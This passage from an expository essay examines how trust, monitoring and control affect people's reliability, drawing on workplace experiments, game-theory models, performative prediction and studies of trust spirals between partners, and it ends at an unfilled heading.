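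Distrust can also persist when the trustor has evidence of trustworthiness, which the shop manager described earlier lacked. A more suspicious manager might give an employee the keys, find the till correct every morning, and conclude that the employee is waiting to steal a larger sum. The employee can't easily prove his honesty by trying to look honest. D'Cruz points out that a customer who makes a show of zipping up her bag before entering a shop may look more suspicious, since confidence tricksters also work hard to seem honest.

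D'Cruz concludes that we have reason to distrust our own distrust. He recommends what he calls humble trust, which involves doubting whether one's suspicions are justified and being curious about who might respond well to trust. He doesn't go as far as Gandhi, who advised people to trust even those they suspect of being enemies. D'Cruz worries that someone else may suffer for such bravery. A bank manager who ignores her doubts about a cashier is risking her customers' savings. She can still be humble without giving him the keys to the vault, by asking whether her doubts come from anything he has done.

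### Biased managers in French supermarkets

*Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) looked for this kind of effect among 204 newly hired cashiers in 34 shops of a French supermarket chain. About 28% had North African or sub-Saharan African names, and the researchers treated them as the minority group. A computer program set the new cashiers' shifts, so they could not choose which managers they worked with.

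The researchers measured the managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words into groups. A manager scores as biased if she is quicker when North African names share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" than when French names do. Biased managers might simply be bad at managing, so the researchers looked at how far minority cashiers' performance fell under them compared with that of majority cashiers in the same shops. These are the differences when a manager's bias was one standard deviation higher:

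| | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers, relative to majority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Absences | 1.6% of shifts | 1 percentage point more |
| Time at work, on days they came in | almost exactly as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

The changes in speed are small, but the increase in absences is large compared with the average, and cashiers could lose their jobs over repeated absences. Glover and colleagues estimate that minority cashiers served 9% more customers than majority cashiers under unbiased managers. Averaged over all managers, the two groups were about equal. So a manager with a typical amount of bias would see little difference between the groups, and wouldn't find out that minority cashiers outperformed majority cashiers under unbiased managers.

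Glover and colleagues think that biased managers mostly kept away from minority cashiers, rather than hovering over them, and that these cashiers then made less effort. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or made them less confident. They were less likely to remember these managers, and said that biased managers gave them less of the unpopular cleaning work. Cashiers generally worked better for managers they remembered.

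Only half of the cashiers contacted answered the survey, so this explanation is less secure than the main result. If it is right, the study is good evidence that a manager's low opinion of people can lower their performance, but not that they have to feel distrusted for this to happen. These cashiers might have done better with more supervision. The test is also a rough measure of distrust, since people's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.56. Random error of this kind usually makes the effect of bias look smaller than it is.

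### The hidden costs of control

The best-known evidence that control itself can backfire comes from an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006). One player, the agent, started with 120 points and could give some to another, the principal, who started with none and received two points for every point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum gift or leave the agent free to give any amount. The experimenters set this minimum at 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each agent stated how much he would give in each case.

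| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A principal who imposed a minimum of 5 received about 24 points on average, compared with 50 for one who left the agent free. A principal who expected selfishness would still always impose the minimum, because an entirely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. Most agents gave less when controlled, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw control as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to impose it. This suggests agents minded the principal's decision more than the restriction.

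The low minimum did the most harm. An agent can take offence at a minimum of 5 as easily as at one of 20, but the lower minimum guarantees the principal much less.

Whether control pays also depends on how many agents are selfish. Suppose that selfish agents give nothing when free and 10 when controlled, while generous agents give 30 when free and, out of resentment, only 20 when controlled. If 40% of agents are selfish, the average gift is

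0.6 × 30 = 18

without control and

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16

with it, so the principal should leave them free. If 60% are selfish, the averages are 12 and 14, and she should use control. The generous agents resent it just as much in both groups.

This may help explain why later experiments gave a milder result. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in total. They again found that many agents gave less under control, but this loss was usually smaller than the principal's gain from agents who would otherwise have given very little. The harm from control therefore seems real, but control is probably a mistake less often than the original experiment suggested.

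Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that the costs disappeared when control seemed legitimate. In one version, the minimum stopped the agent from taking points that already belonged to the principal. In another, the principal did not single out one agent for control. Both conditions are common outside the laboratory. For example, a shopkeeper who counts the till is protecting her own money, and she can count every employee's till.

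Guerra (2002), in *Crowding Out Trust*, examined verification, which lets a trader check a claim instead of trusting the person who makes it. Trustworthy people were willing to punish traders who used verification, or to seek compensation from them, because it took away a chance to be trusted. Honest people may therefore resent being checked, but resentment needn't make them dishonest. For example, a seller might raise his price because the buyer insisted on an inspection, yet still deliver what he promised.

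### What monitoring achieves

In Kosfeld and Falk's game, the principal could restrict what the agent did, but she couldn't learn anything about him by doing so. Monitoring in ordinary life usually leaves people free to cheat but makes it more likely that someone will find out, and it creates a record of what they did.

Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested how monitoring affected cheating at a telephone fundraising company. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by inventing some. The company varied how many false reports it seemed to catch. Some callers cheated more when they appeared to be getting away with it, but a substantial number didn't change their behaviour. How callers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them in general.

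Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag suspicious transactions. Identifiable theft fell by about a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently, rather than from restaurants replacing thieves. The monitoring may have offended some waiters, but not enough to outweigh these gains.

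These studies are stronger evidence for monitoring than the hidden-costs experiments are against it, at least where employees handle money. They took place in real businesses over weeks or months, and the employees could gain by stealing. They provide little evidence about jobs where a manager wants initiative or kindness. A restaurant can flag a missing payment, but a hospital would find it harder to detect that a nurse has stopped sitting with anxious patients because she resents having to log her time.

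Monitoring can also help honest people. If £50 goes missing, an accurate record may clear an employee whom the manager would otherwise suspect. Monitoring gives the trustor evidence that she can use to trust more later, but this evidence only shows how people behave when they know she is checking.

### Why a little enforcement can be worse than none

The law can also deter people from breaking an agreement, but Bohnet, Frey and Huck (*More Order with Less Law*, 2000) argue that more enforcement does not always make people more trustworthy. In their model, a trustor decides whether to sign a contract, and the trustee then decides whether to honour it. Honest trustees always honour it, while opportunists break it whenever they would gain by it. The trustor can tell which kind she is dealing with.

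Suppose that each of them gains 1 if the trustee honours the contract, and that both get nothing if the trustor doesn't sign. If the trustee breaks it, there is a probability p that a court makes him pay. In that case the trustor still gets 1, and the trustee is left with 0.75 after legal costs. Otherwise the trustor loses 1 and the trustee gets 2. An opportunist who breaks the contract therefore receives on average

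0.75p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 1.25p,

which is more than the 1 he would get by honouring it if p is below 80%. The trustor's average result when he breaks it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so if p is above 50% she gains by signing even with someone she knows will break the contract.

| Chance that the court makes him pay | What the trustor does | What an opportunist earns | What an honest trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|
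| 30% | signs only with honest trustees | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | signs with everyone | 1.25, by breaking the contract | 1 |
| 90% | signs with everyone | 1, by honouring the contract | 1 |

When enforcement is weak, trustors choose their partners carefully, so honest people do better. When it is strong, even opportunists honour their contracts. Medium enforcement protects trustors enough that they stop being careful, but it doesn't deter opportunists, who then earn more than honest people. Bohnet and colleagues assume that successful dispositions spread, so honesty should become more common under weak enforcement and less common under medium enforcement. Microlenders such as the Grameen Bank fit the weak-enforcement case. They can't seize collateral from poor borrowers, so they look closely at a borrower's character.

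Bohnet and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, which supported the predicted pattern. But laboratory players may only be learning what pays under the rules of the game, rather than becoming more or less honest. The result also depends on trustors having enough information to tell honest people from opportunists. Without it, weak enforcement gives honest people no advantage, and trustors may stop signing contracts altogether.

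Medium enforcement lowers reliability in this model because trustors become too willing to trust, which lets opportunists prosper. In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, by contrast, agents gave less because they felt distrusted.

### When trust makes people less reliable

Someone known to trust everybody will attract people who want to take advantage of her. The people she deals with will then be less reliable on average, even if her trust doesn't change how any of them behaves. She could reduce this selection problem by choosing more carefully whom she deals with. Her trust causes a different problem if it tempts someone who would otherwise have been honest.

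The fundraising company shows that this can happen when people think they won't be caught. But its callers had no particular reason to think the company trusted them, and may just have thought it was bad at catching false reports. In the trust games described earlier, trustees who believed their partner was confident in them honoured trust more often than others did, or at least no less often. Most people don't seem to exploit confidence by itself. The danger comes from the opportunities to cheat that usually go with it, such as an unlocked till or an invoice that nobody reads.

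Trust might also make an honest person careless. An accountant whose client always signs without reading may stop checking his own figures. The closest evidence is about people who trust each other. Claus Langfred (2004) followed 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members of high-trust teams monitored each other less. These teams did worse when their members also worked largely on their own. The members may have taken less care over their work, or they may have made as many mistakes as anyone else and nobody caught them. Only the first explanation would mean that trust made the members themselves less reliable, so the evidence for this effect is thin.

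People may also find trust a burden. D'Cruz borrows Hawley's example of someone who likes bringing snacks to staff meetings but doesn't want colleagues to count on it, because then it would become a duty rather than a pleasure.

Michael Baer and colleagues (2015) studied a more serious version of this burden among London bus drivers. Feeling trusted by their supervisors seemed to both help and harm the drivers. Those who felt trusted took more pride in their work, and drivers with more pride were less exhausted. But those who felt trusted also felt that they had more work to do and worried more about keeping up their reputation, and both were associated with more exhaustion. More exhausted drivers performed worse.

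This was a survey, so it can't separate the effect of feeling trusted from the effect of extra work. Supervisors may give the hardest routes and the most extra tasks to the drivers they trust most, and that work might be what tires them. A manager could test this by telling some drivers that she trusts them without giving them more work. Still, in many jobs people who are trusted more are also given more to do. If the daughter proves reliable, her parents may also ask her to mind her brother, cook and shop, and she may begin to fail at things she used to do easily.

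### What decides the direction

The effect of monitoring seems to depend on who does it. Harry Barkema (1995) found that, among executives at Dutch companies, those supervised more closely by a parent company worked longer hours, while those supervised more closely by their own chief executive worked shorter hours. A likely explanation is that people see checks by someone they know personally as a judgement on them, but see checks by a distant head office as routine. However, the comparison can't rule out that chief executives supervised people more closely because they were already working less.

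Monitoring can still work when it involves personal contact. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) found that American supermarket cashiers scanned faster when a fast colleague was on shift, especially if that colleague could see them. Being seen by a colleague may work because she is there to do her own job, so the cashier doesn't feel accused but still doesn't want to look lazy in front of her.

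Even an obvious check may cause no offence if the reason for it seems fair. According to D'Cruz, Hieronymi suggests that people may try to earn trust if they think someone's doubts about them are reasonable, but may feel insulted if they think the doubts are unreasonable. A new employee with a conviction for theft may accept the manager counting his till for a few months, but a colleague whose till has been correct for ten years may be furious if she starts counting his. The manager could avoid this by counting everyone's till, which would also protect her from acting on a prejudice about who is dishonest.

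How much the trustee could gain by cheating affects whether the offence is worth causing. Suppose a contractor could add £200 to a bill, and would lose £800 of future work if the client found out. If the client checks one bill in ten, cheating earns him on average

0.9 × £200 − 0.1 × £800 = £100.

The checks deter a contractor who cares only about money if she looks at more than one bill in five. If she checks one in four, cheating costs him £50 on average. If she checks only one in ten, the checks show an honest contractor that she suspects him but don't deter a dishonest one.

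## A mathematical model of trust and reliability that change each other

People who deal repeatedly with someone adjust their trust as they see how that person behaves. If trust affects the behaviour, each adjustment also changes that behaviour. A small model can show where this process ends. The model depends only on how much the trustee's reliability changes when trust changes, regardless of whether he responds out of guilt, pride or resentment.

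### The learning rule

Let T be the trustor's confidence in the trustee, from 0 (she is sure he will fail her) to 1 (she is sure he won't). The response curve, f, gives his reliability at each level of trust. For a bus timetable, f is flat because the bus is equally punctual whatever passengers think. For the daughter in the weekend example, f(0.5) = 0.5 and f(0.8) = 0.8.

After each round the trustor compares the trustee's reliability with what she expected, and closes part of the gap:

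T(next) = T + a[f(T) − T]

The number a, between 0 and 1, is how fast she learns. Suppose she is 60% confident, he is 80% reliable at that level of trust, and a is 0.5. She closes half of the 20-point gap and becomes 70% confident. But if he responds to trust, he may now be 84% reliable, so the remaining gap is 14 points instead of 10.

She stops adjusting her trust when T = f(T). This is a resting point, and her trust is calibrated there because it matches the reliability it produces. On Lee and See's graph of trust against capability, resting points are where the response curve meets the diagonal.

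A curve without jumps always meets the diagonal, since reliability can't be below 0 when trust is 0, or above 1 when trust is 1. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved a similar result for public forecasts, showing that some forecast will still come true after people have reacted to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

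### Which resting points last

A resting point is stable if trust returns to it after a small disturbance. Let s be the slope of the response curve there. If trust is a small amount d above the resting point, reliability is about s × d above it, so after one round the disturbance is

d + a(sd − d) = d[1 − a(1 − s)].

It shrinks if the number in square brackets is between −1 and 1. That requires s < 1 and a(1 − s) < 2.

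A slope below 1 means ten extra points of trust produce fewer than ten extra points of reliability. A trustor who has become slightly too confident then finds the trustee less reliable than she expected, and her trust comes back down. If ten extra points of trust produced fifteen of reliability, the trustee would exceed her raised expectations, she would raise them again, and her trust would keep moving away from where it started. This would still happen if she learned more slowly, but it would take longer.

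In the weekend example, 30 extra points of trust produce 30 extra points of reliability. If the daughter's curve is a straight line between those two levels, every level of trust from 50% to 80% is a resting point, where experience will neither raise nor lower her parents' trust. If instead only 50% and 80% are stable, the curve must cross the diagonal at an unstable point somewhere between them. Parents who start above that tipping point will drift up to 80%, and those who start below it will drift down to 50%.

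The requirement that a(1 − s) be below 2 only matters when trust is strongly self-defeating, with a slope of −1 or lower. Suppose a contractor pads his bills more when a client trusts him, so that his reliability falls by 15 points for every 10 points of extra trust:

f(T) = 1.25 − 1.5T, kept between 0 and 1.

The resting point is 50%. Here is what happens to a client who starts at 60%:

| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
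|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 40% | 35% |
| 2 | 51% | 60% | 73% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 0% |

A client who judges the contractor only by his latest bills swings between complete trust and none. Her trust makes him careless, his carelessness makes her suspicious, and her suspicion makes him honest again, which wins back her trust. If she adjusted her trust only half as far each time, it would soon settle at 50%. Adjusting trust more gradually therefore helps when trust is self-defeating, though it can't make a tipping point stable.

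### Resting points for the Oxford experiment

We can use the equation that Bacharach and colleagues fitted to their trust games as a response curve if we assume that trustees perceive the trustor's confidence correctly. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Version of the game | Response curve | Resting point | Slope there | Trustors' actual average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | 0.21 at every level of trust | 0.21 | 0 | 0.28 |
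| Kind | Φ(−0.80 + 1.32T) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Needy | Φ(−0.80 + 2.17T) | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Trustors were already close to the resting point in the kind version, but far below it in the needy version. A trustor in the needy version who began at 32% confidence and learned with a = 0.5 would find her partners about 46% reliable in the first round. Her confidence would reach about 62% after five rounds and keep rising towards 85%.

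This is only an illustration, because the experimenters told players nothing about each other's choices between rounds, so nobody could learn in this way. The slopes may also be too steep, since they include any effect of projection. Trustees also misjudged confidence slightly. In the kind version they guessed 43% on average when the true figure was 38%. If they always guessed five points too high, the resting point would move from 39% to 44%.

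That error of five points raises reliability by about two and a half points at any level of trust, but it moves the resting point by twice as much, because the trustor notices the improvement and trusts more, which improves reliability again. In general, a small change that adds one point of reliability at every level of trust moves a stable resting point by 1/(1 − s) points, or two points when the slope is one half. With a slope of a third, which is about the most that the experiments with disclosed expectations suggest, the resting point would move by one and a half points.

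None of the three curves has a second resting point, because none is steeper than 1 anywhere. Even a much steeper curve would have no low resting point if it still started at 21%. About a fifth of trustees honour trust whatever their partner expects, so a trustor who expects almost nothing will always find trustees more reliable than expected.

But one person's curve can be far steeper than a group's. The curve for the guilt-averse man with θ = 2 in the partnership game jumps from 0 to 1 at 50%. A trustor who deals only with him faces that jump, while one who meets a new stranger each time faces the average of many such curves, which is more gradual.

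### Two calibrated outcomes

To see what a steep curve does, take an invented trustee whose response curve is Φ(−2 + 4T). It has stable resting points at about 3% and 97%, and an unstable one at 50%, where the slope is about 1.6. Two trustors deal with him (or with two people exactly like him), starting ten points apart and learning with a = 0.5:

| Round | First trustor's confidence | Second trustor's confidence |
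|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 55% |
| 5 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 15 | 4% | 96% |

In the first round, the trustor who is 45% confident in him finds him 42% reliable and concludes that she was a little too trusting, while the one who is 55% confident finds him 58% reliable and concludes that she was too suspicious. Each keeps correcting her trust in the direction the evidence supports. Eventually one thinks he is hopeless and the other would trust him with almost anything, and each is right about how he treats her.

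Neither is ever badly calibrated, because trust and reliability on this curve never differ by more than about nine points. A calibration check at any stage would find little wrong. The gap is also zero at 50%, even though the slightest disturbance there would send trust up or down.

Trust is calibrated in both outcomes, so calibration doesn't show which is better. But the trustor's payoffs in the basic trust game differ. At 97% she averages about 145 by trusting, while at 3% she withholds and keeps her 100. Whether the higher payoff justifies believing more than her evidence supports is a separate question.

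### When past trust moves the curve

So far the trustee has responded only to how much the trustor trusts him now. The lasting change that the parents in McGeer's example hope for would move the curve itself.

Suppose the daughter's curve is Φ(−2 + 4T), and a year of being openly trusted changes it to Φ(−1.6 + 4T). At 50% trust she is now 66% reliable instead of 50%. The new curve stays above the diagonal until trust reaches about 99%, so the low resting point and the tipping point have disappeared. Even if her parents later lost nearly all their confidence, she would keep doing better than they expected and they would eventually regain it. Regaining it might take a long time, because at around 16% trust she exceeds their expectations by less than one percentage point.

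A year of suspicion could do the reverse. If it changed her curve to Φ(−2.4 + 4T), the only resting point left would be about 1%, and a parent who began with complete confidence would gradually lose almost all of it.

Habits can also make trust matter more over a long period than over an hour. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies forecasts that influence the people they are about, when those people are also influenced by their past. In one of its examples, the outcome is 1 plus a fraction of the latest forecast plus the same fraction of the previous outcome. Suppose the fraction is 0.6 and the forecaster always predicts the last outcome. Forecasts and outcomes would settle at 2.5 if the previous outcome had no direct effect, but with that effect each change is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the changes grow without limit.

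The same arithmetic applies until reliability reaches 100%. If each extra point of trust immediately adds a third of a point of reliability, and 70% of any change in reliability carries over to the next round, a lasting increase in trust eventually raises reliability by 0.33/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.1 points for each point of trust. That is enough to make a resting point unstable. So the modest slopes in laboratory games don't rule out tipping points in families or workplaces, though nobody has measured how much of a change in reliability carries over in those settings.

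### Accurate employers and unequal groups

Whole groups can get stuck at different resting points. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who decide which workers to put in a demanding job. An employer sees a worker's group and a test result, but can't see whether the worker is qualified. Workers decide beforehand whether to become qualified, which is harder for some than for others.

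In an example with invented numbers, the job is worth £10,000 to any worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between nothing and £10,000. Qualified workers clearly pass the test 40% of the time, and unqualified workers clearly fail it 70% of the time. All other results are unclear. An employer loses twice as much by promoting an unqualified worker as it gains by promoting a qualified one, so it promotes only people who are more than two-thirds likely to be qualified.

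Suppose employers believe that 70% of group A are qualified. A member of group A with an unclear result is then qualified with probability

0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 82%,

so they promote everyone who doesn't clearly fail. Qualifying raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 100%. That is worth £7,000, so 70% of the group qualify. Now suppose employers believe that only 40% of group B are qualified. The same calculation gives 57%, so they promote only workers who clearly pass. Qualifying raises the chance of promotion from zero to 40%, which is worth £4,000, and 40% of the group qualify.

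Employers are right about both groups, even if the groups started out identical. They would be wrong only if they thought the difference was inborn. Coate and Loury prove that workers and employers are both better off when employers hold the more favourable belief, but a single employer can't bring about that outcome. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so they respond to how employers in general behave. The daughter's parents are in a better position because she responds to them in particular.

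Making employers act as if they trusted group B may not help either. Suppose a law requires equal promotion rates and group B is a tenth of the workforce. Employers may comply by promoting many members of group B who clearly failed the test. If unqualified members have a 70% chance of promotion, qualifying raises that chance by only 30 points, so only 30% of group B qualify. Promotion rates are then 79% in both groups, as the law requires, and employers correctly think less of group B than before. But the same law allows an outcome in which 70% of each group qualify. Coate and Loury show more generally that such a policy is certain to end the stereotype under some conditions and can make it worse under others. In their model, effort raises the chance of promotion most when standards are neither very strict nor very lax, so the response curve can rise at first and then fall.

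Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) created this kind of discrimination in laboratory markets, then paid firms a temporary subsidy for hiring the workers they had been avoiding. Discriminatory hiring almost disappeared but returned to its original level after the subsidy ended, though the effects of long-lasting subsidies persisted somewhat longer. In the model, a temporary intervention has a permanent effect if it moves beliefs past the tipping point. Beliefs in the experiment changed slowly, so they may not have reached that point before the subsidy ended.

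### Stable predictions and best predictions

Computer scientists study the same kind of loop under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower may default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, a prediction is stable if it fits the outcomes it brings about at least as well as any other prediction would. A prediction is optimal if it has the smallest error when each prediction is compared with the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

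In a version of their coin example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5), where p is the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of about 83% minimizes the average squared difference between forecast and result. This forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Its average error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable forecast, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

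Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether a forecaster who keeps refitting her predictions to the latest outcomes will settle on a stable forecast. In the simplest case, which is the learning rule with a = 1, they prove that she will if the slope of the response always stays between −1 and 1 by some fixed margin. If the response jumps, a stable forecast may not exist. For example, when an event happens only if the forecast is below 0.5, her forecasts alternate forever between 1 and 0, like those of the client who learned too fast.

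She can get round this by randomising. If she picks at random between a forecast just above 50% and one just below it, the event happens half the time, and her forecasts are right on average. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that many standard learning methods lead to a stable mixture of this kind however people respond. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to find one by trying far fewer forecasts. Needing fewer trials would also help a trustor, who might have to wait months to see the effect of each new level of trust.

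But stable predictions can be very poor. Perdomo describes an event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A random mixture of forecasts very near 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, yet it has the largest possible average squared error, about 0.25. A forecast of 0 or 1 would be wrong only 1% of the time. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare a stable prediction to someone in an echo chamber, who always meets with agreement because of where she voices her opinions. Instead of refitting endlessly, they recommend first estimating how outcomes respond to different predictions and then choosing the best prediction. The daughter's parents could do the same by varying how much confidence they show from weekend to weekend.

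They would still have to decide what counts as best. Predictive accuracy won't distinguish between the two trustors described above, because a man who is 3% reliable is as easy to predict as one who is 97% reliable.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients predicted by a model to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours benefit most from radiotherapy, but they no longer get it because their outlook is poor. They die sooner, so the model distinguishes long survivors from short ones even better than before. The paper also proves that if such a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed outcomes. By the same reasoning, if the parents' estimate of 50% was correct before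 they began to show confidence in their daughter and is still correct afterwards, showing confidence has made no difference.

### What the model leaves out

The learning rule assumes that the trustor always finds out how reliable the trustee is. But in the basic trust game, she relies on him only if she is more than two-thirds confident. The trustor who starts at 55% on the steep curve would therefore withhold trust, learn nothing and stay at 55%, though she would have reached 97% by trusting him.

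She also sees only individual successes and failures, and has to estimate the probability of success from them. If she learns with a = 0.1, one failure lowers her trust from 55% to 49.5%, just below the tipping point. The trustee fails 42% of the time when her trust is 55%, so luck in the first few rounds may determine whether she ends up confident or suspicious.

The model also leaves out the interpretation of outcomes, which Falcone and Castelfranchi emphasise, and it doesn't let the trustee plan ahead. A swindler, for example, could behave perfectly with small sums to raise T almost to 1, then steal a large one. The trustor's confidence would have been well calibrated until the theft.

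## How trust grows or collapses between two parties over repeated dealings

The model's learning rule tracks one person's trust in another, but people who deal with each other for years usually have to trust each other. Suppose a baker delivers bread to a café every morning and bills the owner at the end of the month. She relies on him to deliver, and he relies on her to pay. Each can also see roughly how much the other trusts them, and this may affect how much they trust in return.

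### How one party's trust affects the other's

When the baker first lets the owner pay monthly instead of in cash, he gives her a chance to cheat him. He may expect her to act as he would, so she may take his trust as a sign that he is honest. If she then pays for some of the bread in advance, she gives him the same reason to trust her.

The baker's trust could also put the café owner off. If he offers credit to every new café without asking for references, she may wonder whether he is also careless about hygiene, or whether he will still be in business next year. She may trust him more if he does ask for references, since it suggests he runs his business properly. Competence and willingness are separate parts of trust in Castelfranchi and Falcone's model. Easy credit is a sign of the baker's goodwill but also of poor judgement, and the owner needs a supplier with both goodwill and good judgement.

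How far a loss of trust spreads depends on how strongly each party reacts to the other's loss. Suppose a late delivery lowers the owner's trust in the baker by 10 points. He notices, and loses half a point of trust in her for every point she has lost in him. She then loses 0.8 of a point for each point he loses. So his trust falls by 5 points, which lowers hers by another 4, then his by 2 and hers by 1.6. Each round multiplies the change by 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, so the losses soon die out.

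If he were touchier and lost 1.5 points for each point she lost, the multiplier would be 1.2 and each round of losses would be bigger than the last. The owner could still prevent a collapse by staying calm. If she lost only half a point for each point he lost, the multiplier would be 0.75 and the losses would shrink each round.

### What caused the outcome?

The baker and the owner also learn from what happens. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that people have to interpret an outcome before they can learn from it. This matters even more with two parties, because they may explain the same event differently. The owner may blame a late delivery on laziness when the baker knows that his van broke down. If she then treats him coldly, he will think he did nothing to provoke it.

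Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish causes inside the trustee, such as skill and motivation, from outside causes, such as good conditions or interference. In their model, the degree of trust is a product:

trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is how strongly the trustor believes the trustee has what he needs in that respect. Willingness is the product of the strengths of two beliefs, that the trustee intends to do the task and that he will persist.

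Suppose the baker has an assistant who makes good bread nine mornings out of ten, but only with the baker standing over him. The baker wants to know whether he can leave him alone. From experience, he thinks that half of all assistants are 90% reliable with or without supervision, and that the other half are 90% reliable under supervision but only 40% reliable alone. Both kinds do equally well when he watches them, so even a hundred supervised mornings would leave the chance that this assistant is the first kind at 50%. One good morning alone would raise it to

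0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 69%,

and one bad morning alone would lower it to 14%.

If the assistant fails when working alone and the oven wasn't to blame, he may have lacked skill while the baker quietly corrected his mistakes, or he may have stopped trying once nobody was watching. An assistant with an ability of 0.5 and a willingness of 0.9 gets the same trust, 45%, as one with an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.5, but the baker should teach the first and motivate the second.

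The formula assumes that the three factors are independent, which may not be true here. Supervision might improve the conditions for the work while making the assistant less willing to do it. It might also affect his confidence if he credits his good mornings to the baker's presence. Castelfranchi and Falcone include the trustee's self-confidence among the things a trustor has to believe in, since it is hard to trust someone who doubts himself.

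An experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland (1958) shows how supervision can keep distrust going. He had supervisors check one of two workers much more often than the other. When the supervisors were later free to choose whom to check, they mostly chose the one they had already been checking, and they trusted him less. Since both workers had produced the same amount, this distrust came from the supervisors' own earlier checks. They apparently thought that he had worked because of the checks, while the other man had worked of his own accord.

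### Evidence for trust spirals

Researchers have to follow people over time to see a spiral. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) complained in *Models of Interpersonal Trust* that most studies of trust measured it only once.

In the best-known early experiment on initial trust, Zand (1972) gave groups of business executives the same facts about a difficult manufacturing and marketing problem, but told half the groups to expect trusting behaviour from one another and the other half to expect the opposite. The high-trust groups were much better at clarifying their goals and exchanging realistic information. They also searched more widely for solutions and were more committed to carrying them out. Boss later used a similar method and also found that high-trust groups solved problems better.

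The groups had the same facts, so differences in the problem can't explain these results. But everyone in a group received the same briefing, so members of the low-trust groups may have been guarded because of what they had been told, not because they saw each other being guarded. To test whether distrust spreads, an experimenter could brief only one member and watch the others.

Mark Serva, Mark Fuller and Roger Mayer (2005) looked for mutual influence directly. They repeatedly surveyed 24 student teams, with both management and development roles, during six weeks of joint software projects. When one team took a risk on another, the second team tended to see it as more trustworthy, trust it more and take risks in return. Donald Ferrin, Michelle Bligh and Jeffrey Kohles (2008) studied both individuals and groups, and found that cooperation was an important link between the two sides' opinions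 of each other. One side's good opinion led it to cooperate, and the other side formed its opinion from that cooperation.

Surveys that compare two parties' trust in each other have trouble ruling out a shared cause. Suppose that teams on easy projects rate each other 8 out of 10, and teams on hard projects rate each other 4, only because hard projects put everyone in a bad mood. The two sides' ratings will match perfectly even if neither affects the other. Repeated surveys help, because researchers can check whether one team's trust in the second week predicts a later change in the other's. But if one team discovers first that the project is going badly, its trust will fall first and the other's will fall later, even if neither team influences the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly changing what one party does and observing how the other responds.

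It also helps to measure people before they meet, because a group's experiences can't have caused differences that already existed. Peterson's *Trust us* describes a study that surveyed 801 MBA students before they arrived, after a week in their assigned groups, at the end of term and after they received their grades. Groups whose members differed more in how readily they trusted people tended to see themselves as less alike, which reduced trust early on and started a downward spiral. But people who differ in how readily they trust may also differ in nationality or working habits, which could have caused the loss of trust instead.

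In other relationships, trust changes much less. *Trust in Global Teams* followed 167 pairs of students in 19 teams scattered around the world, in which an architect, an engineer and a construction manager planned a $5 million building project. Trust was generally stable, with some changes over time. *Communication, trust and performance*, which studied the same kind of team, reports that high trust improved the work of both the trustor and the trustee, though the researchers wanted longer studies to see whether this lasted. A pair can therefore benefit from trusting each other even if their trust doesn't keep growing.

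### A partner who always repays

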